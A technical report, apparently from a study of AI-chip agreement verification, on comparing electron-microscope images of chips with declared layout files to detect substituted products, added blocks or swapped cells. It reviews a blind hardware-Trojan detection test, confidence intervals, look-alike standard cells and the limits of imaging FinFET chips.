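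Comparing cells instead of outlines avoids much of this problem. When Courbon and colleagues have a design file instead of a golden chip, they switch from simple image comparison to pattern recognition, which counts the copies of each standard cell on the die. Rounded corners hardly matter, because every copy of a cell has them. Counting alone would miss two swapped cells, but a substituted product would almost certainly have different totals. Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, suggests comparing the recognised cells with a placement file that lists the position of every gate, which would also detect the swap.

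The templates that Puschner and colleagues cut from images of the chip under examination already include the rounding, the microscope's contrast and the effects of sample preparation. For transistor-layer images, combining such templates with positions from the layout file seems better than using only a layout file or only a golden chip, but this approach does not extend to the wiring.

### Predicting the photograph from the layout

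For wiring, the software can instead predict how each declared shape should look after printing. Engineers already do this to check their masks, but the calculation is slow. Shao and colleagues report that a commercial simulator took about 34 seconds for a patch of 4 by 1.7 micrometres on one server processor. At that rate, a square millimetre would take about 58 days. A laboratory could divide the work among many processors, but a large die covers hundreds of square millimetres and has many layers.

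Their alternative, LithoNet, is a neural network that learns the distortion from pairs of layouts and SEM images. It works in two steps:

1. A first network cleans the SEM images used for training. It removes noise and uneven brightness and returns a black-and-white picture that keeps the curved outlines of the real metal.
2. A second network compares these pictures with the layouts and learns a deformation map, which gives the direction and distance that each point of a drawn shape moves during manufacturing. Applied to a new layout, the map produces the expected outline.

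On test images similar to the training data, LithoNet got 3.8% of pixels wrong, and its outlines were on average 0.41 pixels from the real ones. On unfamiliar patterns at a different scale, the pixel error rose to 11.7% and the average distance to 0.80 pixels. Comparing a chip with such a prediction removes most of the false alarms from rounding and necking, but the software still has to tolerate small differences along every edge.

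The prediction also depends on how the factory ran its machines. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues varied the exposure energy of the lithography machine, and the same layout produced metal lines of different widths. LithoNet learned to reproduce this effect when given the setting as an input. An outside inspector would have to get that setting from the factory or estimate it from the chip. The inspector would also need example chips to train the network, and these would come from the inspected party. If all of them carried the same alteration, the network could learn it as a normal result of manufacturing.

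LithoNet predicts outlines, whereas *Supervised Feature Extraction and Synthesis of Integrated Circuits Micrographs for Physical Assurance* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and Asadizanjani, 2022) generates full images that imitate SEM photographs, mainly because real ones take so long to acquire. In the proposed system, one network turns the layout into synthetic SEM images, and the software cuts out the individual cells. Another network generates further variations of each cell, and a classifier trains on the real and synthetic examples together, so it learns to tolerate variation that the layout lacks. During an inspection, the classifier identifies the cell at each position, and the software checks the result against the design file.

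*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (Lee, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also uses synthetic images for training only. They started with 505 small SEM images of a smart card chip and generated 5,000 synthetic ones, each with a map of its structures. A segmentation network trained on the synthetic set did better on real images than the same network trained on 350 real ones. This is safer than using synthetic images as the reference, because a flaw in one training image makes the network only slightly worse, while a flaw in a reference image creates a false mismatch at that spot or, worse, hides a real one.

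### How factories compare wafers with design data

Chip factories have a similar problem every day, because they need to find printing defects before they spend weeks adding further layers. One solution is die-to-database inspection, in which an electron-beam machine images part of a wafer and software finds the corresponding place in the design data. The software then traces the printed outlines and measures how far each edge is from its intended position. Edges that are too far off may indicate a broken line, a bridge between two lines or a drifting machine.

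Factories also get false alarms because they cover a wafer quickly by using a wide field of view at low resolution, which makes defects small and noisy and distorts the image. Newer software therefore learns what a normal image looks like for a given piece of layout. It predicts a range of brightness values for each pixel instead of a single value, as well as the misalignment between the image and the layout.

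Suppose the software expects a brightness of 180 in the middle of a metal line, with a standard deviation of 5, and 120 at its edge, with a standard deviation of 30. A pixel 20 units too dark would be four standard deviations off in the middle of the line, and the software would flag it. The same error at the edge would be well within the normal range, because edges shift a little from one print to the next.

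An outside inspector could in principle use much of this software, including the alignment, the tolerance for rounded shapes and the learned ranges. But the inspector's samples would be harder to work with. The factory sees each layer on a clean, flat wafer soon after printing it, and can measure the pattern in the light-sensitive coating before etching. It can also return to a suspicious spot for a better picture. The inspector receives a finished die and cannot take another picture of a layer that the laboratory has polished away. The factory can also learn from thousands of examples of normal output, while the inspector may have only a handful of dies.

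Factory inspection mostly looks for accidental defects, which nobody is trying to hide and which do not appear in the database. If someone altered the design data before the factory made its masks, the wafers would match the altered data and the inspection machine would find nothing wrong. Good results in factories are therefore evidence that software can match images to layouts at advanced nodes, but only weak evidence that an outsider could catch a factory that controls both the masks and the file.

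Factories use a similar reference to the golden chip in die-to-die inspection, where a machine compares neighbouring dies on the same wafer. Hitachi's *Semiconductor Inspection System for Next-generation*, an older product overview, says that logic chips need this comparison for a major part of their inspection. Memory also allows a comparison between repeated cells within one die, which used to be about twice as sensitive. Comparing dies works well for random defects because two dies seldom have the same defect in the same place. But a flaw in the mask can appear on every die, so the comparison misses it. Comparing a suspect chip with a golden chip made from the same altered masks would fail for the same reason.

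### Who certifies the golden chip?

In Trojan research, the client can sometimes get a golden chip from a trusted factory or an earlier batch. A treaty inspector would normally get one from the inspected party, so someone has to check that the chip is what the party says it is.

The obvious way to check a golden chip is to compare it with the declared layout. This has every difficulty of a layout comparison and requires the file that a golden chip was supposed to make unnecessary. It also normally destroys the chip, leaving only images and perhaps some unexamined dies from the same wafer, which should have been made with the same masks. However, the comparison is needed only once for each product, so the inspector can do it slowly and on several dies.

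A trusted inspector who follows a wafer through the factory can confirm where and when the factory made the chip, but would still need the layout, electrical tests or access to the masks to determine which circuit is on it. Inspectors could instead buy the golden chip on the open market, ideally from stock sold before anyone proposed an agreement, when the party had little reason to prepare chips for an inspection. This works only for commercial products, and it establishes only that the golden chip is the one customers received.

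Electrical tests can provide some independent evidence. A processor that runs its advertised software at its advertised speed is unlikely to be a mislabelled networking chip. Tests are much less useful for detecting a dormant function that needs a secret trigger. *Golden Gates* (2019) combines electrical testing with SEM imaging and uses "golden gate circuits" as a reference for recognising the other gates. Such circuits could help establish what a given type of cell does, but the inspected party would have to build them into its design.

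In *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022) try to do without a golden chip by comparing signal delays along symmetrical paths within one chip. Manufacturing variation should affect both paths alike, so a difference in delay suggests that something extra is loading one of them. They report a false positive rate below 3%. However, a treaty inspector needs to know whether a chip matches its declared design, and this method can't establish that, because an undeclared AI processor can also have matching delays along its symmetrical paths.

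Layout files need certification too. Lee and colleagues describe hardware assurance as checking a chip against "design layouts with verifiable provenance", meaning that the client can establish where the file came from. A dated and sealed registration would show that the inspected party submitted a particular file before production and did not change it afterwards, but it would not make the design acceptable. A file has the advantage that experts can read it directly, whereas they can learn a golden chip's function only by testing it or reconstructing its circuit from images.

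### What an uncertified golden chip can still show

A golden chip can show whether later production has changed, even if nobody can say exactly what the chip does. Suppose an inspector takes twenty dies from a production line when the agreement begins, photographs two, and seals the rest. A year later, the inspector takes new dies from the line and photographs them in the same way. If the line has switched to another product, the images will differ almost everywhere. Simple software would be enough to detect this, without a layout file.

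The sealed dies matter because microscopes and preparation methods change. A laboratory with new equipment could open a sealed die and photograph it alongside the new sample, instead of relying on old images from another machine. Supplying the dies need not cost the factory much. Courbon (2018) proposes taking only non-working chips from the wafer, so that the factory has no fewer chips to sell. A rejected die normally has the same pattern as a good one, apart from its defect, but an inspector should choose among the rejects instead of accepting those the factory offers.

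This check is most useful when the inspector has good reason to trust the first sample. If a factory was already making a forbidden chip when the inspector arrived, its chips would match the golden chip every year. An honest factory could fail the comparison, because manufacturers revise their products to fix errors or improve yield. Courbon shows images of two generations of a similar 65 nm chip side by side, and software could list the differences between such images. But someone who knows what the changed circuits do would have to decide whether a revision is harmless, so each revision would need either an updated layout file or a newly certified golden chip.

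## How well has the comparison done in blind tests?

Most public evidence on the accuracy of layout comparison comes from one experiment, the four-chip test by Puschner and colleagues. One team hid ten changes in each chip, and another team looked for them. The second team found 37 of the 40, and all three misses were exchanged logic cells on the 28 nm chip. Finding 37 is a good result for a method that photographs only one layer, but the sample is small, and the first team placed the changes at random instead of choosing ones that would be hard to find.

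### How one team hid the changes

The researchers altered the layout files instead of the chips because a chip with a real Trojan would have needed its own production run. According to Ruhr University Bochum, Thorben Moos had designed several chips during doctoral research and ordered them from a factory, so the group had both the files and the finished chips. Moos then edited the files. The people checking the chips compared them with the edited files without knowing exactly what to look for or where.

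An "added" cell in this test is therefore a logic cell from the original design that the edited file shows as a filler cell, so the chip seems to contain an undeclared gate. A "replaced" cell is a logic cell that the file shows as a different logic cell. According to the dataset record by Puschner and colleagues, each file contains four "added" cells and six "replaced" cells, and every change is between cells of the same size. One slide in the researchers' talk reverses these numbers, but the results in the same talk match the dataset record.

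The software only detects mismatches between the file and the chip, so it doesn't matter which one someone altered. A factory that really added a gate would also have to wire it up, which might leave further traces, but this search covered only the transistor layer and would have missed them. For a treaty inspector, altering the file is arguably a more realistic test than adding a real Trojan, because it pairs an unaltered chip with a false declaration.

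The test was less independent than a formal examination would be. The two teams published together, and the files contained only two kinds of change, added cells and replaced cells, each of which had its own routine in the software. An outside examiner could have included other changes, such as a missing gate or a rerouted wire.

### The results by node

Puschner and colleagues report the following results. The totals in the last column are sums of their figures.

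| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 | 3,410,580 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 | 5.951 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| False positives, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| False positives, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 | 496 |
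| Imaging time (hours) | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 | about 146 |
| Computing time (hours) | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 | about 4 | about 14 |

Added cells were easier to detect because a filler cell should contain no vias. The software found all of them, with 21 false positives among 3.4 million cells. Puschner and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because putting a gate into empty space is also the easier way to insert a Trojan. Replaced cells are harder to spot, and at 28 nm the software missed half of them.

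The 90 nm chip has the largest features in the table but produced 136 false positives, while the 65 nm chip produced six, so the results do not get steadily worse as nodes get smaller. With only one chip per node, the test cannot separate the effect of feature size from those of the cell library, the sample preparation, the microscope settings and the thresholds the operator chose. The researchers expected that a more advanced microscope or better software would improve the result at 28 nm.

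If the software flagged all 161 cells affected by debris or dust, dirt caused almost a third of the 517 false positives. Dirt probably did not hide any of the changes. With 40 changes at random positions among 3.4 million cells, the chance that even one was in an affected cell was about one in 500.

Most of the 500 false positives mentioned in Ruhr University Bochum's press release came from the 28 nm chip. The table shows only 157 on the three chips with larger nodes, among 1.9 million cells. The press release gives the figure of 500, among more than 1.5 million cells, directly after describing the three larger nodes, so a reader could easily take it to refer to those chips.

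### From a list of suspects to a verdict

The software lists suspicious cells, which a person then has to check. On the 65 nm chip, the list had 16 entries, ten of them real changes. On the 28 nm chip, it had 367 entries, seven of them real, so a reviewer would have looked at about 52 cells for each change found. At five seconds per cell, the whole list would take about half an hour. The missed changes are the bigger problem, because a reviewer has no reason to look at cells that aren't on the list.

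How long the list gets depends partly on the operator. The instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the code that the research group published with the test, describe a good deal of manual adjustment:

1. The operator finds the four image tiles that show the corners of the cell area and enters the corner coordinates.
2. On about every fifth tile, the operator notes how far the declared cells are from the visible ones. The program interpolates between these offsets to correct the alignment elsewhere.
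3. The operator sets the detection threshold very low, looks at what the software flags, and raises the threshold until few genuine cells remain.

The instructions advise against spending more than a day on this. In interactive mode, the program then stops at each suspect and shows the image to a person, who saves the cell or moves on.

An inspector could tune the software in the same way, because nearly all cells on a chip are genuine and the operator can recognise false positives without knowing where the changes are. But the published score applies to one choice of thresholds, and stricter settings might have found the three missed cells while producing a much longer list of flagged cells. A searcher who knows that a chip contains exactly ten changes can also keep looking until all ten turn up, whereas an inspector does not know whether there are any.

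All four files contained changes, so the test included no chip that should have passed. A genuine 28 nm chip would presumably have produced about the same 360 false positives, and the inspector would have had to clear every one before declaring a match. The researchers would have needed to include unedited files, without telling the searchers, to measure how often a reviewer wrongly accuses an honest factory.

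The false positive rates range from about one in 95,000 cells at 65 nm to one in 3,300 at 90 nm. These rates should be low enough to tell a substituted product from the declared one, but the test did not include this case. A direct trial would compare a chip with the layout file of another product made from the same cell library.

### How much can forty changes prove?

The searchers found 92.5% of the changes, but a different random set of 40 could have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval gives the range of detection rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For the 95% interval, the usual exact method (named after Clopper and Pearson) looks for two rates. At the lower rate, p_low, searchers would find 37 or more changes only 2.5% of the time. At the upper rate, p_high, they would find 37 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

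Σ (k = 37 to 40) C(40, k) · p_low^k · (1 − p_low)^(40 − k) = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to 37) C(40, k) · p_high^k · (1 − p_high)^(40 − k) = 0.025

C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k changes out of 40. Solving the equations gives 79.6% and 98.4%. When the searchers find all n changes in a group, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is simply the n-th root of 0.025. The same calculation for smaller groups gives much wider ranges:

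| Group | Found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 37 of 40 | 80% to 98% |
| Added cells, all nodes | 16 of 16 | 79% to 100% |
| Replaced cells, 90, 65 and 40 nm | 18 of 18 | 81% to 100% |
| All changes, 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Replaced cells, 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |

People are likely to quote the first row, but it is the least informative because it treats all 40 changes as equally easy to find, which they almost certainly were not. If all 24 replaced cells had been equally hard to find, the chance that all three misses would fall among the six at 28 nm is C(6, 3) / C(24, 3), or 20 in 2,024, about 1%. So the 28 nm chip does seem to have been harder, but six cells are far too few to say how much harder. The result would fit a true detection rate of either one in five or four in five.

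Even a perfect score would not have shown, with 95% confidence, that the software finds at least 99% of random changes. For that, the searchers would have needed to find 299 out of 299. Making hundreds of changes would have taken little effort, since they exist only in a file.

Testing more random changes would narrow these intervals, but it would not measure how well the software detects changes chosen to escape notice. A random position is most likely to hold a common cell, and most pairs of cells in these libraries look clearly different from the back. An attacker would choose a pair that looks almost the same. The detection rate for such swaps could be close to zero even if the rate for random swaps were 99%.

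### A second attempt on the same images

In 2026 researchers analyzed the same four sets of images using the method that compares only via positions. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original software had missed. The table compares the two attempts for replaced cells only.

| Node | Found in 2023 | False positives in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False positives in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
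| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

At 28 nm, the newer method found twice as many replaced cells as the original method, with about a quarter of the false positives. Both methods used the same 2023 images, so those images must have contained enough information to find the three cells the original method missed. The newer method found them through careful geometry, without the machine learning or better microscope the original researchers had hoped for.

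At 65 nm, the software mistook bright artefacts for vias and flagged almost 1% of all cells. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each flagged cell would need about seven hours, which is tedious but possible on a chip this small. Template matching had found the same six cells with only six false positives. Using template matching for the 65 nm chip and via positions for the other three would give 24 finds and 143 false positives in total.

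That combination benefits from hindsight, but an inspector could often make the same choice without knowing the answers. If one method flags 5,000 cells all over the die and the other flags a dozen, the first method's flags probably come from the images rather than the chip. If both flag thousands of cells in the same block, the factory may have changed that block.

The perfect score deserves less weight than one from a fresh blind test. Moos, who had edited the files, took part in the reanalysis, and the original paper had already published pictures that let others check their finds. The researchers also developed their method on the same images they used to score it. They would need to test it on new chips, or at least on new edits they had not seen, to show that it does as well elsewhere. A score of 24 out of 24 gives an interval of 86% to 100%, but this ignores any advantage from developing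 and scoring the method on the same data.

The newer method cannot tell apart cells with identical via patterns, which some pairs in the 28 nm library have. It found all six replaced cells with just 91 false positives, so the random draw probably did not include a swap between two common cells of this kind. An informed cheat would be most likely to use such a swap.

### Other tests and the problem of repeating them

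Newer work has focused on better image analysis, often on small samples. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) used a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from noise and removes it step by step, to turn SEM images into clean, layout-like pictures. They used hydrofluoric acid to dissolve the metal layers of a microprocessor from an internet-connected device, then photographed the exposed gate layer. Their software detected altered shapes with over 91% accuracy.

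The area was about 156 by 156 micrometres, or 0.2% of the die. Puschner and colleagues examined almost 250 times as much silicon. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this kind of search because it combines missed changes with false positives. In the four-chip test, software that never flagged anything would have been right about 99.999% of the cells while missing all 40 changes. An inspector needs to know separately how many changes the software found and how many genuine shapes it wrongly flagged.

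Another possible problem is how Maitra and colleagues split their images, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Laid side by side, 1,296 images of the stated size would cover a square about 212 micrometres wide, not 156. If the image size and the 156-micrometre width are both right, neighbouring images overlapped by roughly a quarter of their width, and the test images may have contained strips of silicon that were also in the training images. The scores would then be better than they would be on a new part of the chip.

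Few groups publish enough for others to check such questions. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found 30 published artifacts (software, images or other research material) among the 187 papers. Two research assistants tried to reproduce the key results from each, spending at least six hours before giving up, and succeeded for only seven. All the tools they could obtain ran. The other attempts failed because pieces were missing, such as datasets, correct answers to score against, or the scoring program.

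A failed reproduction means that outsiders cannot confirm the original result, though it may still be correct. The survey also excluded papers mainly about Trojans, so the figure of seven out of 30 describes related research, such as recovering a circuit from images, more than tests of layout comparison. But the two areas share many laboratories and methods, so an inspectorate that wanted to adopt a published tool should expect to rebuild and retest much of it.

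The four-chip test is unusually open. The download is about 300 gigabytes, and emsec supplies a configuration for each chip that should regenerate the published results. The 2026 reanalysis showed that others can reuse the images for new work. But the layout files omit the drawings inside the cells and the wiring above them, so nobody can use the files to test a method that needs either.

Puschner and colleagues also left the positions of the 40 changes out of the dataset, but they offer to send them, with the unedited files, to researchers who ask. A new group could therefore still take the test blind if it finalized its list of suspected changes before requesting the answers.

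## How small a change can the comparison catch?

Comparing a chip with its layout can catch a change as small as one standard cell, and sometimes a single via, as long as the change is visible in the image. Researchers have tested only small changes. Large changes matter more in an AI agreement, and the evidence for them is indirect but clearly suggests that the comparison would catch them too.

| Change | What differs in the image | Does the comparison catch it? | Evidence |
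|---|---|---|---|
| Different product | Nearly the whole die | Almost certainly | Inference, no blind test |
| Added or missing block | Thousands to millions of neighbouring cells | Very probably | Inference, no blind test |
| Added cell | Vias where the file has a filler cell | Yes, in all 16 cases | Blind test |
| Replaced cell | Usually several vias in one cell | Usually, if the cells are random | Blind test and a later reanalysis |
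| Difference of one via | One bright spot | Often | Simulated swaps on real images |
| Visible geometry unchanged | Nothing the method can use | No | Simulated swaps for look-alike cells, no test for other changes |

Vashistha and colleagues also rank changes by size, but they look for Trojans, so their ranking runs only from an exchanged gate to an added capacitor. Even the largest change they rank would be among the smallest in an inspection of AI chips.

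### Products and blocks

Published die photographs give a rough idea of how different two products look. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 AI processor, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made its successor, the 910B. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, compared photographs of the two compute dies and found them massively different. The older die measures 456 mm², while TrendForce, a market research firm, gives about 665 mm² for the 910B, so an inspector could tell them apart by measuring them. The size difference between two generations of Nvidia's largest graphics chips is smaller but still obvious. Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* (2025) lists the newer die at 762 mm² and the older one at 616 mm².

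Examining the die can also answer questions that a product's specifications leave open. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Huawei's second generation had fewer AI cores than the first. They could not tell from the specifications whether Huawei had made a smaller die or activated fewer cores on a similar one. The second-generation die measures about 665 mm², so it is clearly not smaller than the first.

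Die size alone does not identify a product, though. AMD's MI355X has compute dies of 110 mm², the same area as those in the earlier MI300X, but nearly twice the computing throughput. Tom's Hardware's *AMD discloses how the Instinct MI355X doubled per-CU throughput* (2026) explains that AMD redesigned the matrix hardware, cut the active compute units on each die from 38 to 32, and moved to a newer manufacturing process. Measuring die area would not reveal these changes, but comparing almost any patch of logic with the declared layout should.

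Commercial laboratories already study AI chips block by block. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) covers one of Nvidia's main data centre processors. Its *Enflame S60 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) covers a Chinese accelerator, including the layout of its digital blocks and the area taken up by logic, memory and other circuits. An inspector who also had the declared layout should find it even easier to notice an extra or missing block.

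The four-chip test suggests how small a substituted block could be and still stand out. On the 28 nm chip, 1,000 average cells would fill a square about 26 micrometres wide. The software wrongly flagged about one cell in 4,100 there, so a genuine block of this size would usually contain no false alarms. If the factory had put a different block in the square, it would probably contain hundreds of flags, even if half the positions happened to hold the right cell. Dirt can also cause a cluster of flags, but a reviewer would see the dirt, and a second die is unlikely to have it in the same place.

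A much coarser image might be enough to detect blocks. Vashistha and colleagues list fields of view from 20 to 1,500 micrometres, each 2,048 pixels wide. At 500 micrometres, each pixel covers 244 nm. That is far too coarse to recognise a gate, but the 1,000-cell block would still be about 100 pixels wide. The image could show that something occupies the square, though probably not what it is.

### Single cells and single vias

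Puschner and colleagues found all but three of the single-cell changes in their test, but none of those changes was a missing cell. Maitra and colleagues simulated additions and deletions by editing shapes in the reference images. Their software detected 90% to 92% of additions and 97% to 99% of deletions. The shapes covered 1,000 to 5,000 pixels. At the stated 23 nm per pixel, the smallest would measure about 0.53 square micrometres, slightly smaller than the average cell on the 28 nm chip.

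The detection rate barely changed with shape size, so these shapes were probably not close to the smallest that the software could detect. It is also unclear what the percentages measure. One is 90.45% for a set of ten altered images, which is impossible if each image had one alteration that the software either found or missed. The figure may be the share of the altered area that the software recovered.

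Dorschel and colleagues tested the hardest cases separately, because random replacements reveal little about them. For each of the four cell libraries, they took the ten pairs of cell types that look most alike. They compared every cell of one type with the reference for the other, as if the layout file had named the wrong type, and counted how often the software accepted the false label.

At 90 nm, comparing via positions gave almost no errors except on the most similar pair, which it could not tell apart. Template matching accepted nearly all the false labels for all ten pairs. At 65 nm, where bright artefacts spoil the images, the via method missed at most about a fifth of the swaps for eight pairs and about half for the other two. At 40 nm, every method failed on the most similar pair. At 28 nm, the via method failed on five pairs but did much better on the rest.

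Those remaining five pairs at 28 nm each have a similarity score of 0.99, and at least one of them differs by a single via. If two cells share every via but one, their score is

similarity = (n − 1) / n

where n is the number of distinct via positions in the two cells together. With ten positions, the score is 0.90. A score of 0.99 therefore points to large cells with around 100 vias.

If two cell types share 99 vias and differ in one, only that one can show which type is present. If the software misjudges that spot in 5% of images, it will mislabel about 5% of the cells, no matter how well it finds the other vias. A swapped cell's match score is only about 0.01 higher for its true type than for the declared one, so a rule that flags a cell only when another type fits much better would miss the swap. To catch these swaps, an inspector could check the deciding spot in every cell of the two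 types, ideally on more than one die.

### Cells that look the same

The 2023 test did not show whether the searchers missed three cells at 28 nm because the images were noisier or because the cells were more alike. To find out, Dorschel and colleagues scored their reference cells against each other. Each reference combined 50 instances of a cell type, which removed most of the noise.

They compared only cell types of equal width, because a cell of another width would not fit into the same place in the row. They also left out pairs with the same function, since swapping those would not change the logic. The last column of the table gives the share of the chip's cells that belong to an identical pair, calculated from their counts.

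| Node | Mean similarity of all pairs | Pairs with identical via patterns | Cells on the chip that belong to such a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 8,298 (1.8%) |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 31 (0.003%) |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 9,631 (0.66%) |

For two cells with equal numbers of vias, a score of 0.37 means about 54% of the vias coincide, and 0.50 means two thirds do. A typical pair is therefore easy to tell apart in all four libraries, even at 28 nm. The few identical pairs matter more than the mean score when checking for deliberate changes.

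How often a design uses identical cell pairs also matters. The single pair at 90 nm accounts for a larger share of its chip than all five pairs do at 28 nm, because both of its cells are common. The single pair at 40 nm hardly occurs. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips therefore differ more than 500-fold in exposure, even though each has one identical pair.

A sharper microscope of the same kind would not distinguish the cells in these pairs, because it would show the same vias in the same places. Combining 50 images already removes most of the noise that a better instrument would remove, and the cells still match. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that a method based on vias could not tell them apart even with perfect samples, no noise and no variation in manufacturing. Some pairs do show slight structural differences elsewhere in the image, but it is unclear whether software could use these to classify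 individual cells.

Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would help tell some similar cells apart, though the sample is harder to prepare. It would do little for pairs whose contacts to that layer are also in the same places. More generally, this imaging cannot detect some changes, including changes in doping, the impurities that control how silicon conducts.

Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common at smaller nodes, because packing circuits more tightly makes the cells more regular. This is plausible, but they studied only one library per node, and only the 28 nm library stands out. The mean hardly changes between 90 nm and 40 nm. The 40 nm library has the fewest very similar pairs and the 65 nm library the second most, so the number does not rise steadily as the node shrinks. Another company's 28 nm library might contain no identical pairs, so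 the study cannot show whether the node or the library's designer is responsible.

Other libraries add only a little evidence. *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images* reports detecting 100% of the standard cells in an encryption circuit at 90 nm and 92.78% at 32 nm, using only the contact layer. These results also suggest that smaller nodes are harder, but the software had to work out the cell library itself, so it may have missed cells for reasons unrelated to look-alikes. Dorschel and colleagues also mention that Liu and others studied a 55 nm library and found no identical via patterns, but warned that many cells were similar. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the FinFET libraries used in current AI chips.

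### Leaving the look-alikes out

Designers can avoid the problem by not using these cells. The five identical pairs at 28 nm contain nine cell types, because one type belongs to two pairs. Each type comes in eight variants, so Dorschel and colleagues gave their layout software 72 instructions, each excluding one variant. When they tried this on a 28 nm layout of Ibex, a small processor core, the new layout needed 0.013% more area and 0.022% more power, and its timing was 0.047% worse. The same percentage increase in area on an 800 mm² die would be about 0.1 mm².

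If two cells look alike in the image, the designer has to leave both out of the layout. If the designer left out only one, a factory could still substitute it for the other, and the image would match the design file. With both left out, the factory could still substitute either one for another cell, but the image would no longer match the file.

It is unknown how much leaving out cells would hurt the design of a large AI processor. The Ibex layout targeted only 50 MHz, whereas the MI355X runs at 2,400 MHz, and losing certain cells may matter more when designers need the highest possible speed. The test also covered only the identical pairs. Leaving out pairs that differ by one via would make inspection more reliable, but it would leave designers fewer cells to use.

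An agreement could turn this advice into a rule, for example by requiring that cells with different functions in a registered library differ in width or via pattern. Dorschel and colleagues suggest that the makers of future libraries go further and give every cell type its own via pattern. A general rule would work better than a list of banned cells, because a party might use a library that no outsider has studied or draw its own cells. Experts would need to check each library only once, either from its drawings or from images of a chip made with it.

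Such a rule makes sense only for new designs. A chip already in production would need a new layout and new masks, which would cost a lot for a small gain. The party would also have to disclose what each cell does, because the inspector could not otherwise tell a harmless pair of cells from a harmful one.

Unless outside experts review the design closely, the gain is small, because the party can draw the gate it wants into the layout file. Swapping a few cells cannot turn a networking chip into an AI processor, though it can matter for security. Dorschel and colleagues showed, in a design they never manufactured, that two or three swapped cells can defeat a processor's access controls. The rule seems worth having if an agreement includes a close review of the design. If inspectors only want to know which product a factory makes, negotiators should probably spend their effort elsewhere.

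### Which sizes matter for a production declaration

The changes that matter most for a production declaration are large, because computing power takes up area. Huawei has published a die photograph and floor plan of the original Ascend 910, reproduced by the server hardware site ServeTheHome. The compute die has 32 AI cores. Each takes up less than 1/32 of the die (about 3%, or 14 mm²), because the die also holds memory interfaces and links to other chips.

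At the cell density of the 28 nm test chip, 14 mm² would hold about 22 million cells. A real core is smaller than 14 mm², but the Ascend 910 is made on a denser process, so a core should still contain millions of cells. Adding one core to a declared design of 32 would raise its peak performance by about 3%. A cheat who wanted a worthwhile increase would therefore probably have to change far more than the single cells changed in the published tests.

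AI chips differ in how they divide their area. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives the floor plan of Google's first in-house AI chip. One matrix multiplication unit takes up a quarter of the die, data buffers 37%, connections to the outside 10%, and control circuits 2%. An inspector could hardly overlook a missing or extra matrix unit on such a chip. Links between chips may need closer attention, because they take up much less area than the arithmetic circuits but can determine whether thousands of processors can work together.

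A manufacturer can raise the output of each compute unit without making the die larger, as the MI355X shows, so comparing block outlines is not enough. An inspector should also compare cells inside each important kind of block, using images sharp enough to recognise them.

Even sharp images will not show which units the manufacturer has disabled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, the full A100 die has 128 compute units, but Nvidia enabled only 108 in the first version. A version with all 128 enabled would have 19% more usable units with the same layout. To find out how many units are enabled, an inspector would have to run the chip before the laboratory takes it apart.

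## Which imaging methods can resolve leading-edge chips?

Published research on recovering circuits from finished chips mostly covers the 28 nm node and older ones. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed papers on imaging chips. Of the 40 that specified a node, most covered planar chips from the 180 nm to 28 nm nodes, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four covered FinFET chips, and none covered gate-all-around transistors. Another 39 papers did not specify a node.

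Scanning electron microscopy and X-ray ptychography can both resolve the finest wires on a leading-edge chip, so microscopes are not the main reason for this gap. However, electron microscopy destroys the chip, and ptychography needs a particle accelerator. Commercial laboratories also work on newer chips than most academics do. TechInsights, for example, has produced floor plans of current AI chips, though these show blocks rather than cells.

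Karadağ and colleagues warn that current nodes cannot be properly verified because of this lag. They may be too pessimistic about commercial and government laboratories, which publish little. But there seems to be no public blind test of layout comparison on a FinFET chip, so nobody outside those laboratories knows how many changes an inspector would miss.

### What fins and sheets change in the image

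In a planar chip, trenches surround flat patches of silicon whose shapes differ from cell to cell, which helps software recognise the cells. A FinFET chip instead has narrow parallel fins of about the same width, and designers make a transistor stronger by adding fins. The gates cross the fins at regular intervals. Different cells therefore look more alike, and software probably has to rely more on the contacts and on where the factory has cut a fin or a gate.

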